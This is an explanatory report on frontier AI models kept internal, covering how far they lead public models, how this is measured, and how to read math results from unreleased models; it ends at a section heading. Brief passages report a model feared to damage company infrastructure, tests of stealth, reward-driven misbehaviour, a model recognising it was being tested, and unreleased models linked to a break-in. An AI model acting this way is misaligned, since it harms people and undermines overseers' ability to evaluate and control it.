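# Public and government awareness of AI progress when the strongest models stay internal

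## Internal-only models and who knows about them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use those models for their own work before selling access to others. A model here means the trained software behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work while nobody outside has access. An internal-only model is one deployed this way, whether or not outsiders have heard of it. The public frontier is the set of most capable models that the general public can use at a given date. The internal-public gap is how far the best model inside a company is ahead of that frontier, measured in months or in points on a capability scale.

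AI companies were keeping strong models internal before there was a debate about the practice. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee told a journalist that in May 2022 the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which came out half a year later. Both examples appear in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues), a primer published in April 2025 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The primer put internal deployment on the policy agenda. It defined the term as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". It also reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to cover in-house use, but it found no working governance of such use.

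The evaluation group METR had already made the underlying argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, posted on 17 January 2025. It argued that safety tests timed to a product launch come too late, because thieves can steal a model and employees can misuse it long before any customer sees it. Apollo added a definition, the legal survey and a set of recommendations. Later work kept the vocabulary, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same definition. California, New York and the European Union have since adopted rules that address risks from internal use (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

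### From the end of training to public release

A model on its way to the public usually passes through five stages. They overlap, and a company can stop at any of them.

| Stage | Who knows it exists | Who knows what it can do | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | The staff who trained it, and management | Nobody in full; the training team has early scores | The training team |
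| Internal use | Employees, sometimes only one group of them | Employees, from daily work and in-house tests | Employees |
| Safety testing | Employees and invited testers | The company, and testers within their own subject | Anyone the company invites |
| Limited release | Partners, and the public if the company announces it | Partners at first hand; others from company documents | Partners, within their contracts |
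| Public release | Everyone | Anyone who tries it, though users take time to find its limits | Any user, subject to safeguards |

Training has no clear end point. Developers save successive snapshots of a model and keep several versions of it, including a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards and complies with any request. By this point the training team may already suspect that the model is unusual. Anthropic suspected this of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong abilities in computer security, and for the first time held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before most staff could use it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried that the model might damage its infrastructure. The model passed the review, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

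Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. Outsiders had first heard of it through a leak in late March, and the company then confirmed that it was testing the model. Meanwhile, employees were learning what it could do by using it. Stix and colleagues had predicted that companies would discover many hazards this way, only after a failure. Anthropic did report finding problems in its safety processes after internal use began.

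Formal safety testing runs alongside this everyday use, and invited testers are the only outsiders with access. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government bodies, who tested it for cyberattack skills, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and signs that people could lose control of it. OpenAI had similar arrangements in late 2024. Its *Early access for safety testing* lists in-house teams, outside "red teamers" (people who attack a model to find its faults), independent testing organisations, and the American and British AI safety institutes. In both cases the company chose the testers, so a model can go through this stage without any outsider having a right to see it.

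A company can announce a model months before releasing it. OpenAI presented o3, a model that spends longer reasoning before it answers, in a livestream on 20 December 2024, which Willison (2024) followed in *Live blog*. The company showed early test results and invited safety researchers to apply for access by 10 January. Customers got the model on 16 April 2025, as Kahn (2025) reported that day in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*. OpenAI (2025) described o3 and the smaller o4-mini as the smartest models it had released. For the 117 days between announcement and release, anyone could learn that o3 existed and read the scores OpenAI had chosen to show, but almost nobody could check those scores.

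The four-month interval for o3 runs from announcement to release, while the six-week interval for Mythos Preview runs from first internal use to announcement. Neither covers the full time the model stayed internal. OpenAI must have had o3 working for some time before the livestream, since it already had results to present.

With the April announcement, Anthropic moved Mythos Preview to a limited release, meaning access for chosen partners or government bodies but not for the general public. The partners were organisations that maintain important software, and their contracts restricted them to cybersecurity work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also published a system card, the long technical report that normally accompanies a product launch. This was the first one it had published for a model it was not putting on general sale. Readers learned a great deal about the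 model from the card, but Anthropic decided what to disclose.

Even a public release may not give the public full access to the internal model. Anthropic later released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for the general public, with safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5 users can test most of what the underlying model does, but not the abilities that worry governments most.

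### Why companies hold models back

The reason companies give most readily for withholding a model is that its safeguards are unfinished. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This skill is useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it, so a filter has to tell them apart. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general release. It noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold the model, so a rival with the same model and a similar rulebook could have sold it.

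Cost was also a reason to keep the model internal. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos*, a commentary on the model, quotes Anthropic as calling it "very expensive" to serve and as wanting to make it much more efficient before any general release. Running a model for a few thousand employees takes far less hardware than running it for millions of customers. A public release also requires product work. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists misuse filters, interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal review, and extra training in skills such as slide design that customers want and AI researchers don't need. This work takes staff time away from the next model.

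That points to a less comfortable motive, which is the edge a better model gives its owner in AI research. In September 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote on social media that the company's model Astra had probably been "our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available, and that some plans had moved forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the remark alongside OpenAI's figure that, by mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent time for every human workday. A product lead's social media post is weak evidence for the size of the effect, and the agent figure measures usage, not results. Still, the post is an insider's statement that exclusivity had some value. Stix and colleagues expected this motive to strengthen until income from selling access looks small next to what a company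 gains from the equivalent of millions of extra researchers.

Releasing a model also helps competitors, who can use it in their own research or collect its answers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, which is called distillation. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues for prompt release but concedes that this help to other developers is plausibly the biggest downside of releasing. It is harder to show that fear of distillation has kept any particular model internal. Anthropic cited safety and cost to explain its handling of Mythos Preview. Claims about competitive motives come mainly from outside analysts reasoning about incentives, though Sottiaux's remark is a rare piece of direct support.

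Sometimes the government, rather than the company, holds back a model. By mid-2026, the US government had delayed Claude Fable through export controls and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Patel expects political fear to discourage releases indirectly too. If each release visibly threatens another group of workers, companies may prefer to improve their models internally to avoid the reaction.

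Some models could stay internal permanently. Safe Superintelligence has said that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it will not release anything it builds before then. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a debate within both companies about reserving future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

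### Three kinds of ignorance

Kwon and Casper observe that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what those systems can do, or how companies use them. Fixing one of these gaps may not fix the others, though people tend to group all three as "secrecy". After OpenAI announced o3, for example, outsiders knew the model existed but still depended on the company to learn what it could do.

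Officials can't use most legal powers over a model they don't know exists. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Kwon and Casper point out that officials would first have to know which developer to ask, and that a purely internal system gives no outward sign that it exists. Legislators who write such a power can easily overlook this and believe the power is sufficient.

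Security agencies have a more immediate stake, because the newest internal model is the one most worth stealing. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a foreign state that waits for public releases stays behind, while one that steals an internal model catches up at once. An agency cannot help guard a model it has never heard of. METR grants that hiding a model's existence gives some protection, which is a fair reason not to tell the public but a much weaker reason not to tell the agency in confidence. Voters judge AI by the products they can try, which can trail well behind internal models. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* puts the average gap at Anthropic between late February and late September 2026 at about five points on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.

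People can know a model's name **without knowing what it can do**. Suppose a security agency had heard in February 2026 that Anthropic had a new model called Mythos. Unless the agency also knew that Mythos could break into major operating systems unaided, it would have had no reason to hurry anyone into repairing them. In METR's example, people who don't know that image generators can produce convincing photographs of events that never happened won't know to distrust suspicious pictures, so whoever has the generator can fool them. Legislators are "flying blind", as the AI Frontiers essay puts it, and may spend their time on the chatbots and faked videos they can see while more serious abilities develop elsewhere. Disclosure can only partly solve this, because the company itself doesn't fully know what a model can do during the first weeks of use.

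**Not knowing how a company uses a model** is the hardest of these gaps to close from outside. The same model carries very different risks as a chat assistant and as an agent that can edit the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Kwon and Casper report that companies often run helpful-only versions in-house for research. They stress that internal use shapes everything the public later receives, because a company that has its best model design the next one is setting the pace of future releases, and no outsider can examine that choice. A legislator who sees only finished products will therefore misjudge how much time there is to act.

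Internal-only models matter to voters because of the power they give the people who control them. METR doubts that society wants a few individuals to decide in secret how to use such systems. Security agencies are concerned partly with accidents. Mills attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, to unreleased models, so internal use can harm outsiders who never had access to the model. An accurate description of how a model is used may be wrong within two months, because companies keep retraining internal systems and connecting them to new tools, without the version numbers and launch dates that mark changes in a public product.

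## Estimating how far internal models are ahead of public ones

The available evidence suggests that the strongest internal models in 2026 were roughly two to four months ahead of the best public ones. That evidence is thin, consisting mostly of a think tank's unexplained figure, one researcher's guess and the scores Anthropic published for its own unreleased models. A lead measured in months is also hard to interpret, because models seem to have improved far more in two months in late 2026 than in two months a year earlier.

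### Dates, scores and outside testers

The simplest method is to count the days from a model's first internal use to its public release. This requires no test results, but it measures how long the company held the model back. That can differ from how far the model was ahead of public ones, because rivals may release models in the meantime.

OpenAI's o3 shows the difference, but measuring it requires a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch fits a statistical model to the results of many benchmarks, or standard AI tests, to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. This lets readers compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

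By Epoch AI's figures, o3 scores 146.8, while o1, the best public model when OpenAI announced o3, scores 142.3. So o3 began with a lead of about 4.5 points. By the week before it went on sale, a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 144.0 and cut that lead to under three. The model had lost more than a third of its advantage before customers could use it. (Epoch scored the version OpenAI eventually sold, which may differ from the one it showed in December.)

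A company can also test its unreleased model on the same benchmarks used for public models and publish the scores. Outsiders can then see the size of the lead directly, but they have to trust the company's reported scores. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and for three more unreleased models in December.

Evaluators who have tested both internal and public models could remove that dependence. METR is the best placed, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models in February and March 2026. *Progress Report* (2026), METR's summary of the results, found that when progress was easy to check, AI agents at these companies could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at strategy and stealth. The summary doesn't compare these models with the public ones of the time, so it gives no estimate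 of the gap.

A direct comparison between internal and public models can find no gap even when ordinary users are months behind, if it counts models as public once they are publicly documented. Mythos Preview, for example, had a published system card while only Anthropic's partners could use it. Evaluators may also know more than they can publish. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

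### Estimates for early 2026

The most explicit estimate comes from *Under the Radar*, a paper by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. It puts the undisclosed models of early 2026 "about two months ahead of the public frontier". The paper gives no calculation or source for this figure, so the estimate deserves little weight on its own. Its only example of a delayed release is o3, a model OpenAI had already announced.

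A slightly earlier guess was close to the same figure. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt (2026) described the field as of the start of April using METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% reliability, Greenblatt put the best public models at a bit over an hour and the best internal ones at a bit under two, a gap of slightly less than one doubling. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, estimates that this measure had been doubling every three to four months, so the internal models would be two to three months ahead. Greenblatt warned that some of the post's claims were highly speculative. The institute was writing after that post appeared, so the two figures may not be independent.

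Mythos Preview points to a longer lead. The same essay estimates from Anthropic's chart, which uses the company's own version of the ECI, that Claude Opus 4.6 (released 5 February 2026) scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic's models had been gaining 15.7 points a year, so the eight-point gap equals about six months of progress at that earlier pace.

That is the strongest case for a lead as long as six months, but it overstates the gap between internal and public models, because the public frontier includes other companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, available since 5 March, already scored 2.4 points above Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's scale. If the two scales are comparable, Mythos Preview led the best public model by about 5.5 points, or a little over four months.

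Anyone following only Anthropic's public releases would have missed the jump in capability. The company released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, but Opus 4.7 was on the old trend line, scoring less than one point above Opus 4.6 on Epoch's scale.

### What a two-month lead is worth

Multiplying a lead in months by the pace of progress gives the lead in ability. Epoch AI's study of a different gap, between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, provides an estimate of that pace. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That is 2 points a month, so a two-month internal lead is worth about 4 points.

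Now suppose progress doubles in speed and companies still release each model after two months. The same lag now amounts to 8 points. Epoch likens 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's customers waited eight and a half months for. An observer who tracked only the lag would report no change, even though the advantage of people inside the company over everyone else had doubled.

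A doubling in the pace of progress has a near precedent. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. The rate for converting months of lead into ECI points is less certain. OpenAI gained about one point a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, half the rate obtained by dividing Epoch's two averages. At one point a month, a two-month lead equals 2 points, or 4 if the pace doubles. The lead in points doubles whichever rate is used, but its size depends heavily on the rate.

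Anthropic's December figures give a real case to compare with this arithmetic. They come from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, which reports measurements of released and unreleased Claude models. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 lists the values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The article in one place dates the launch of Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic announced it in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. All the scores in this table are on Anthropic's version of the ECI.

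| Month in 2026 | Unreleased model | Best Claude model released by the end of the month | Lead | Lead over the previous best release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9 | 8.9 |

Anthropic's internal models passed Fable 5.2's score of 179.4 sometime between August and September, so in November the public was two to three months behind Anthropic's best internal model. That lag was about the same as the early-2026 guesses. But the internal models had gained 10.5 points since August, or 3.5 a month, so the lag now meant a gap of almost 7 points.

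It is less certain that the lead grew steadily through the autumn. The values are dated by month, not day, so a public model may have appeared before or after that month's internal one. The last column assumes it appeared after. The lead rises down both columns, but it rose only from 5.9 to 6.9 if Fable 5.1 came out after August's internal model and Fable 5.2 came out before November's. Brinton's average of about five points for late February to late September fits either reading.

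### Perplexity as a yardstick

Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use a measure called perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on perplexity and pause at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue.

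Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, the model learns to guess the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Researchers then show it text that it has not seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log(probability given to each correct token)

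perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, meaning it would be as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI reports the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and measures it on its own internal source code.

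OpenAI and Anthropic both included unreleased models in their figures. OpenAI included one from November with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model. Anthropic's three unreleased models had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, compared with 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan confirmed that the model with the lowest loss was the strongest in internal use at Anthropic. By these figures, both companies had models in November with stronger pretraining than any they sold.

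Perplexity scores can't show which company was further ahead. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score changes with the data set, the training method and the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), so Anthropic's lower scores don't mean its model is better.

Differences in loss are also hard to convert into months of progress. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved enormously, and that the loss then fell steeply. According to 机器之心, METR calculated that OpenAI's loss had been falling about four to ten times faster since early 2026, while growth in ECI scores had not sped up nearly as much.

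Loss is an attractive measure because it puts broad ability into one number and, unlike an ordinary benchmark, doesn't run out of hard questions. Developers can also measure it before the later stages of training. If they reported it promptly, officials could learn about a strong model before the developer's employees started to rely on it.

Kaplan accepts loss as a research and forecasting tool but objects to using it as a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. On OpenAI's curve, GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. Lorica (2026) singles out the same pair in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 is lower than o3's, but it scores only 137. A limit between those two losses would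 have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the stronger o3 through.

Kaplan also expects companies to game the number. A developer could change how it winds down pretraining, or let the test text become less like the training text. Either change would make the loss look worse without harming the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. A company that wanted to look weaker on capability tests would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

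The remaining objection is more about safety than measurement. A cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. Kaplan supports this with Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, in which the misalignment score (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. He calls the evidence preliminary because the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

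Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but his main objection doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic's index, because Epoch's scores rank GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 in the same order. His objection implies that loss can be an early sign that a stronger internal model exists, but is a poor guide to how much stronger the finished model will be.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

Some internal models are **unfinished research models**. Anthropic's August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5, which the company released the following month, but it scored 1.6 points lower on the capability index, possibly because it had not yet gone through the full later training. A score for a model like this understates what the company will have in a few weeks. Scores can also overstate what staff have available, since a research model may score very well but cost too much for them to use every day.

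**Company-chosen benchmarks** are harder to correct for. Anthropic's version of the ECI mixes public tests with private ones, and the company may tune its models more closely to the private ones. Anthropic also tested Claude models at their best internal settings but OpenAI's models at their public settings. Outsiders can partly check Anthropic's index by comparing it with the original ECI on older models, and the two agree to within about two points for o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. They can't do this for the unreleased models whose lead is being estimated.

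**Saturated tests** make the strongest models harder to measure. By April 2026, Greenblatt considered METR's original time-horizon test mostly saturated at 50% reliability, meaning that the best models scored too high for it to measure them accurately. The ECI is less affected because it combines many tests, but its scores are still uncertain. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2 with a range from 155.4 to 165.8, which is wider than any of the leads in the table. Two models' scores probably share some of the same error, so the difference between them may be more certain than either score.

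A step from 178 to 186 on the ECI may not represent the same gain in ability as a step from 150 to 158. The essay *General capability* compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the spacing of the scale. It also suggests that a shared measurement artefact could explain why both the ECI and METR's time horizon sped up in 2024. An overall score can also miss a gap in one field. The public may never catch up in the biology and computer-security work that Fable 5 blocks, however short the average lag becomes.

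Finally, none of the methods above work for **developers that have released no models or scores**. The America First Policy Institute says the US government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence for this reason. The late-2026 scores come from Anthropic alone, and OpenAI's figures give only a loss. The internal-public gap depends on the best internal model at any company, so if a developer that has released nothing is ahead of Anthropic, the true gap is larger than these estimates.

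## Reading results announced from unreleased models

Companies rarely publish scores for their internal models. Outsiders more often learn about such a model when the company announces something the model did. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 geometry conjecture. Most of these announcements are about mathematics, where people can check an answer without access to the model. Outsiders usually learn much less about the model than about the result.

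### The 2025 Olympiad

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students. The model solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Alexander Wei, the OpenAI researcher who announced the result, said it was a general-purpose reasoning model that had worked under exam conditions, in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet or other tools. OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical skill for several months. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, AI Frontiers pointed out that the model with stronger mathematical skills was still unreleased.

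Three former Olympiad medallists graded the answers for OpenAI, which also posted the proofs publicly. The Olympiad's own graders marked the answers of a Google DeepMind model that got the same score, but did not mark OpenAI's.

The main strength of this evidence is that OpenAI didn't choose the problems. The questions were new, and everyone could see that the model had failed one of the six. But OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, what the run cost, or how many draft answers the model produced for each one it submitted. OpenAI announced the result within days of the exam, but the model might have been able to pass a similar exam months before.

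### The Riemann hypothesis

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* gave outsiders an early look at Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A staff member had asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a particular function, and Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians validated the work, and two outside experts examined it at short notice. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

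In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, "working with Claude". Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof filled more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge had not yet written a conventional paper, but he published millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs.

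Lean users write both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the permitted axioms and the steps before it. People still have to confirm that the code states the theorem they care about, but they don't have to follow the proof to know that it is correct. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) noted that outside experts had not reviewed Alpöge's proof when he announced it. Their review matters mainly for understanding the proof, since Lean can check its correctness.

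The biggest unknown is how much of the work was Alpöge's. "Working with Claude" could mean anything from a single prompt to months of expert steering. It is also unclear when Claude became able to do this. Its failure in August suggests that the ability appeared in the following three months, but that is weak evidence, because the same model might have succeeded with more time or better guidance. Alpöge also seems to have held the result back for a while. He called the timing of the announcement "horrible" but said he could not bear to wait even longer (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude*, 2026).

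### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any smooth space that can be matched continuously to the four-dimensional sphere can also be matched to it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that cannot be matched to it smoothly. OpenAI posted a proof in Lean and six papers totaling about 465 pages (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*).

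Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) found that OpenAI had not run Lean on the proof when it added the files to its public repository, and that it labelled them "unchecked". According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a separate public build ran the code within a day and Lean accepted the central theorem, with a proof that used only Lean's standard axioms and skipped no steps.

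The formal proof in Lean establishes that the conjecture is false, using a different method from the lead paper. It doesn't cover the papers' proof that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, so specialists have to check that part by reading it.

OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the model. It attributed the papers to an unnamed internal model, without saying whether this was the system behind its results earlier in the autumn or a stronger successor. The first day's reports gave no figures for attempts or cost and did not describe what people had contributed.

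### What a checked proof leaves open

If Lean accepts a proof, the result is correct. If the company is also honest about where the proof came from, the model must be able to produce work at that level, with whatever help it had. But Lean doesn't check whether a result is new. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI executive announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had actually found existing solutions in the literature, and Lean could have accepted all ten.

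**The number of attempts** affects how much a success shows about a model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers from one internal model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the papers fall into 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. An earlier batch of ten solutions came without a count of attempts. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), repeated an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would be a success rate of 2%. Without a published count, outsiders had little other evidence of the success rate.

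Two results that look alike in a headline can take vastly different amounts of computing power. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result in the October release took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If failed attempts took just as long and are not in that average, each family took about 32 hours. Even that is small next to OpenAI's September effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that this run used 10,000 AI agents and took 88 hours. Staff can use a skill every day if it takes only a few hours of computing, but very few organisations could afford the Navier–Stokes run.

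**How much humans helped** is the most disputed point, as the Navier–Stokes proof illustrates. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the problem with AI tools for almost a year and made a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI acknowledged that it began its own effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize, had been solved. Both accounts appear in Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that news of the pair's work also led OpenAI to concentrate on a neglected part of the problem. Even if AI agents wrote every line of the proof, knowing that a problem can be solved, and roughly how, is a valuable hint. The October papers are better evidence of independent skill, because OpenAI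 says nearly all of them came from a single prompt to a single agent.

The **breadth** of a model's skill is easier to judge from many results than from one. By 21 September, OpenAI's model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics, so its skill wasn't confined to fluid equations. But mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answers. Internal models did much worse at strategy in METR's tests, so proofs are a poor guide to how a model would manage a project.

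A model may have had an ability for some time before its developer announces it. OpenAI gave unusually detailed dates for its September result. It began training the model on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, and the agents reached their solution on 5 September. OpenAI announced the result three days later, so the public heard about this ability almost at once, but people outside OpenAI still couldn't use the model a month later.

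None of this measures the gap between internal and public models, which also depends on what public models can do. Buckmaster and Alpöge had relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so experts using a public model had got at least part of the way to a solution. A fair comparison would give the best public model the same problem, computing power and hints.

### Questions to ask

Mathematicians have already drawn up a list of what companies should disclose. After OpenAI approached several of them about an advisory board, they formed an independent and unpaid group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). The group drew on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community for its recommendations, AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). It wrote them to protect mathematics, but several also help outsiders judge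 a hidden model. Together with the cases above, they suggest these questions for any announcement:

- Which model produced the result, and has the company announced anything else from it?
- Who chose the problem, and how many comparable problems did the model fail to solve?
- How much computing power did the work take, including failed attempts?
- What did people contribute, from the first prompt to the final edit?
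- Who has checked the result, and does the check cover everything the company announced?
- Did the answer already exist in published work?
- When could the model first do this, and why is the company announcing it now?
- Can the best public model do the same with equal effort and help?

OpenAI's October release answers more of these questions than most announcements do, since it includes the number of problems tried and an estimate of the computing used. But AGMAI had asked for a summary of the model's reasoning for every result, and OpenAI published only ten summaries.

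AGMAI would prefer that companies stop testing private models on advanced mathematics problems altogether, because the tests let them get ahead of everyone else in the field. OpenAI replied that such tests help it develop tools for scientists. But if a company stopped the tests and still kept the model internal, outsiders would lose one of the few signs of what the model can do.

### How companies choose what to show

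Because companies mostly announce successes, an unreleased model can look stronger than it is. A model that solves only one hard problem in a hundred would still produce 40 impressive results from 4,000 attempts. In September, OpenAI set its agents to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems and announced a solution to one. Readers could work out that success rate only because OpenAI had described the whole effort. Anthropic's account of Claude's failure in August is also unusual, though it accompanied news of a success.

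Companies also choose when to announce results. Scientific American reports that OpenAI held its proof of another well-known conjecture, about cycles in networks, until the day GPT-5.6 Sol was fully released to the public. The Navier–Stokes effort began with rumours about a competitor. A cluster of announcements may therefore reflect a product launch or rivalry between companies as much as a sudden gain in ability.

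Choosing which results to announce can also make hidden models look weaker than they are. A company can publish a proof with little risk, but publishing a working method for breaking into an operating system would help criminals. Anthropic did disclose Mythos Preview's hacking skills when it explained why it was withholding the model. Otherwise, such abilities may come to light only through an accident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep quiet about models that speed up their own research.

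An announced result therefore sets a minimum for what a model can do in that field, given enough computing power and help. Companies have good reasons to stay silent about hacking, biology and AI research, so a lack of announcements in those fields is not evidence that internal models are weak in them.

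## Checking whether the public and officials misjudge where AI stands

Most people have underestimated AI in recent years, but hidden models seem to account for only a small part of the error. More often, people overlook what companies have already released or published, or fail to extrapolate from it. The evidence for this is reasonably good for forecasters and the general public but poor for officials.

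We can tell the two causes apart by checking when someone held a belief. Suppose a legislator thought in early March 2026 that no AI could break into a major operating system unaided. That would have been a fair reading of the public evidence, because Mythos Preview was in use only inside Anthropic. By May the belief would have been out of date, because anyone could read the model's system card.

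Surveys seldom record beliefs precisely enough for this, but the size of an error can also help show whether secrecy caused it. Secrecy about current models can't put someone much further behind than the gap between internal and public models, which was roughly two to four months in 2026. An error caused by secrecy should also shrink once the model goes on sale, while people who overlook public models will probably overlook the next one too. If secrecy matters a great deal, employees who can see the hidden models should judge AI progress better than outsiders who follow the field just as closely.

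### The supposed slowdown of August 2025

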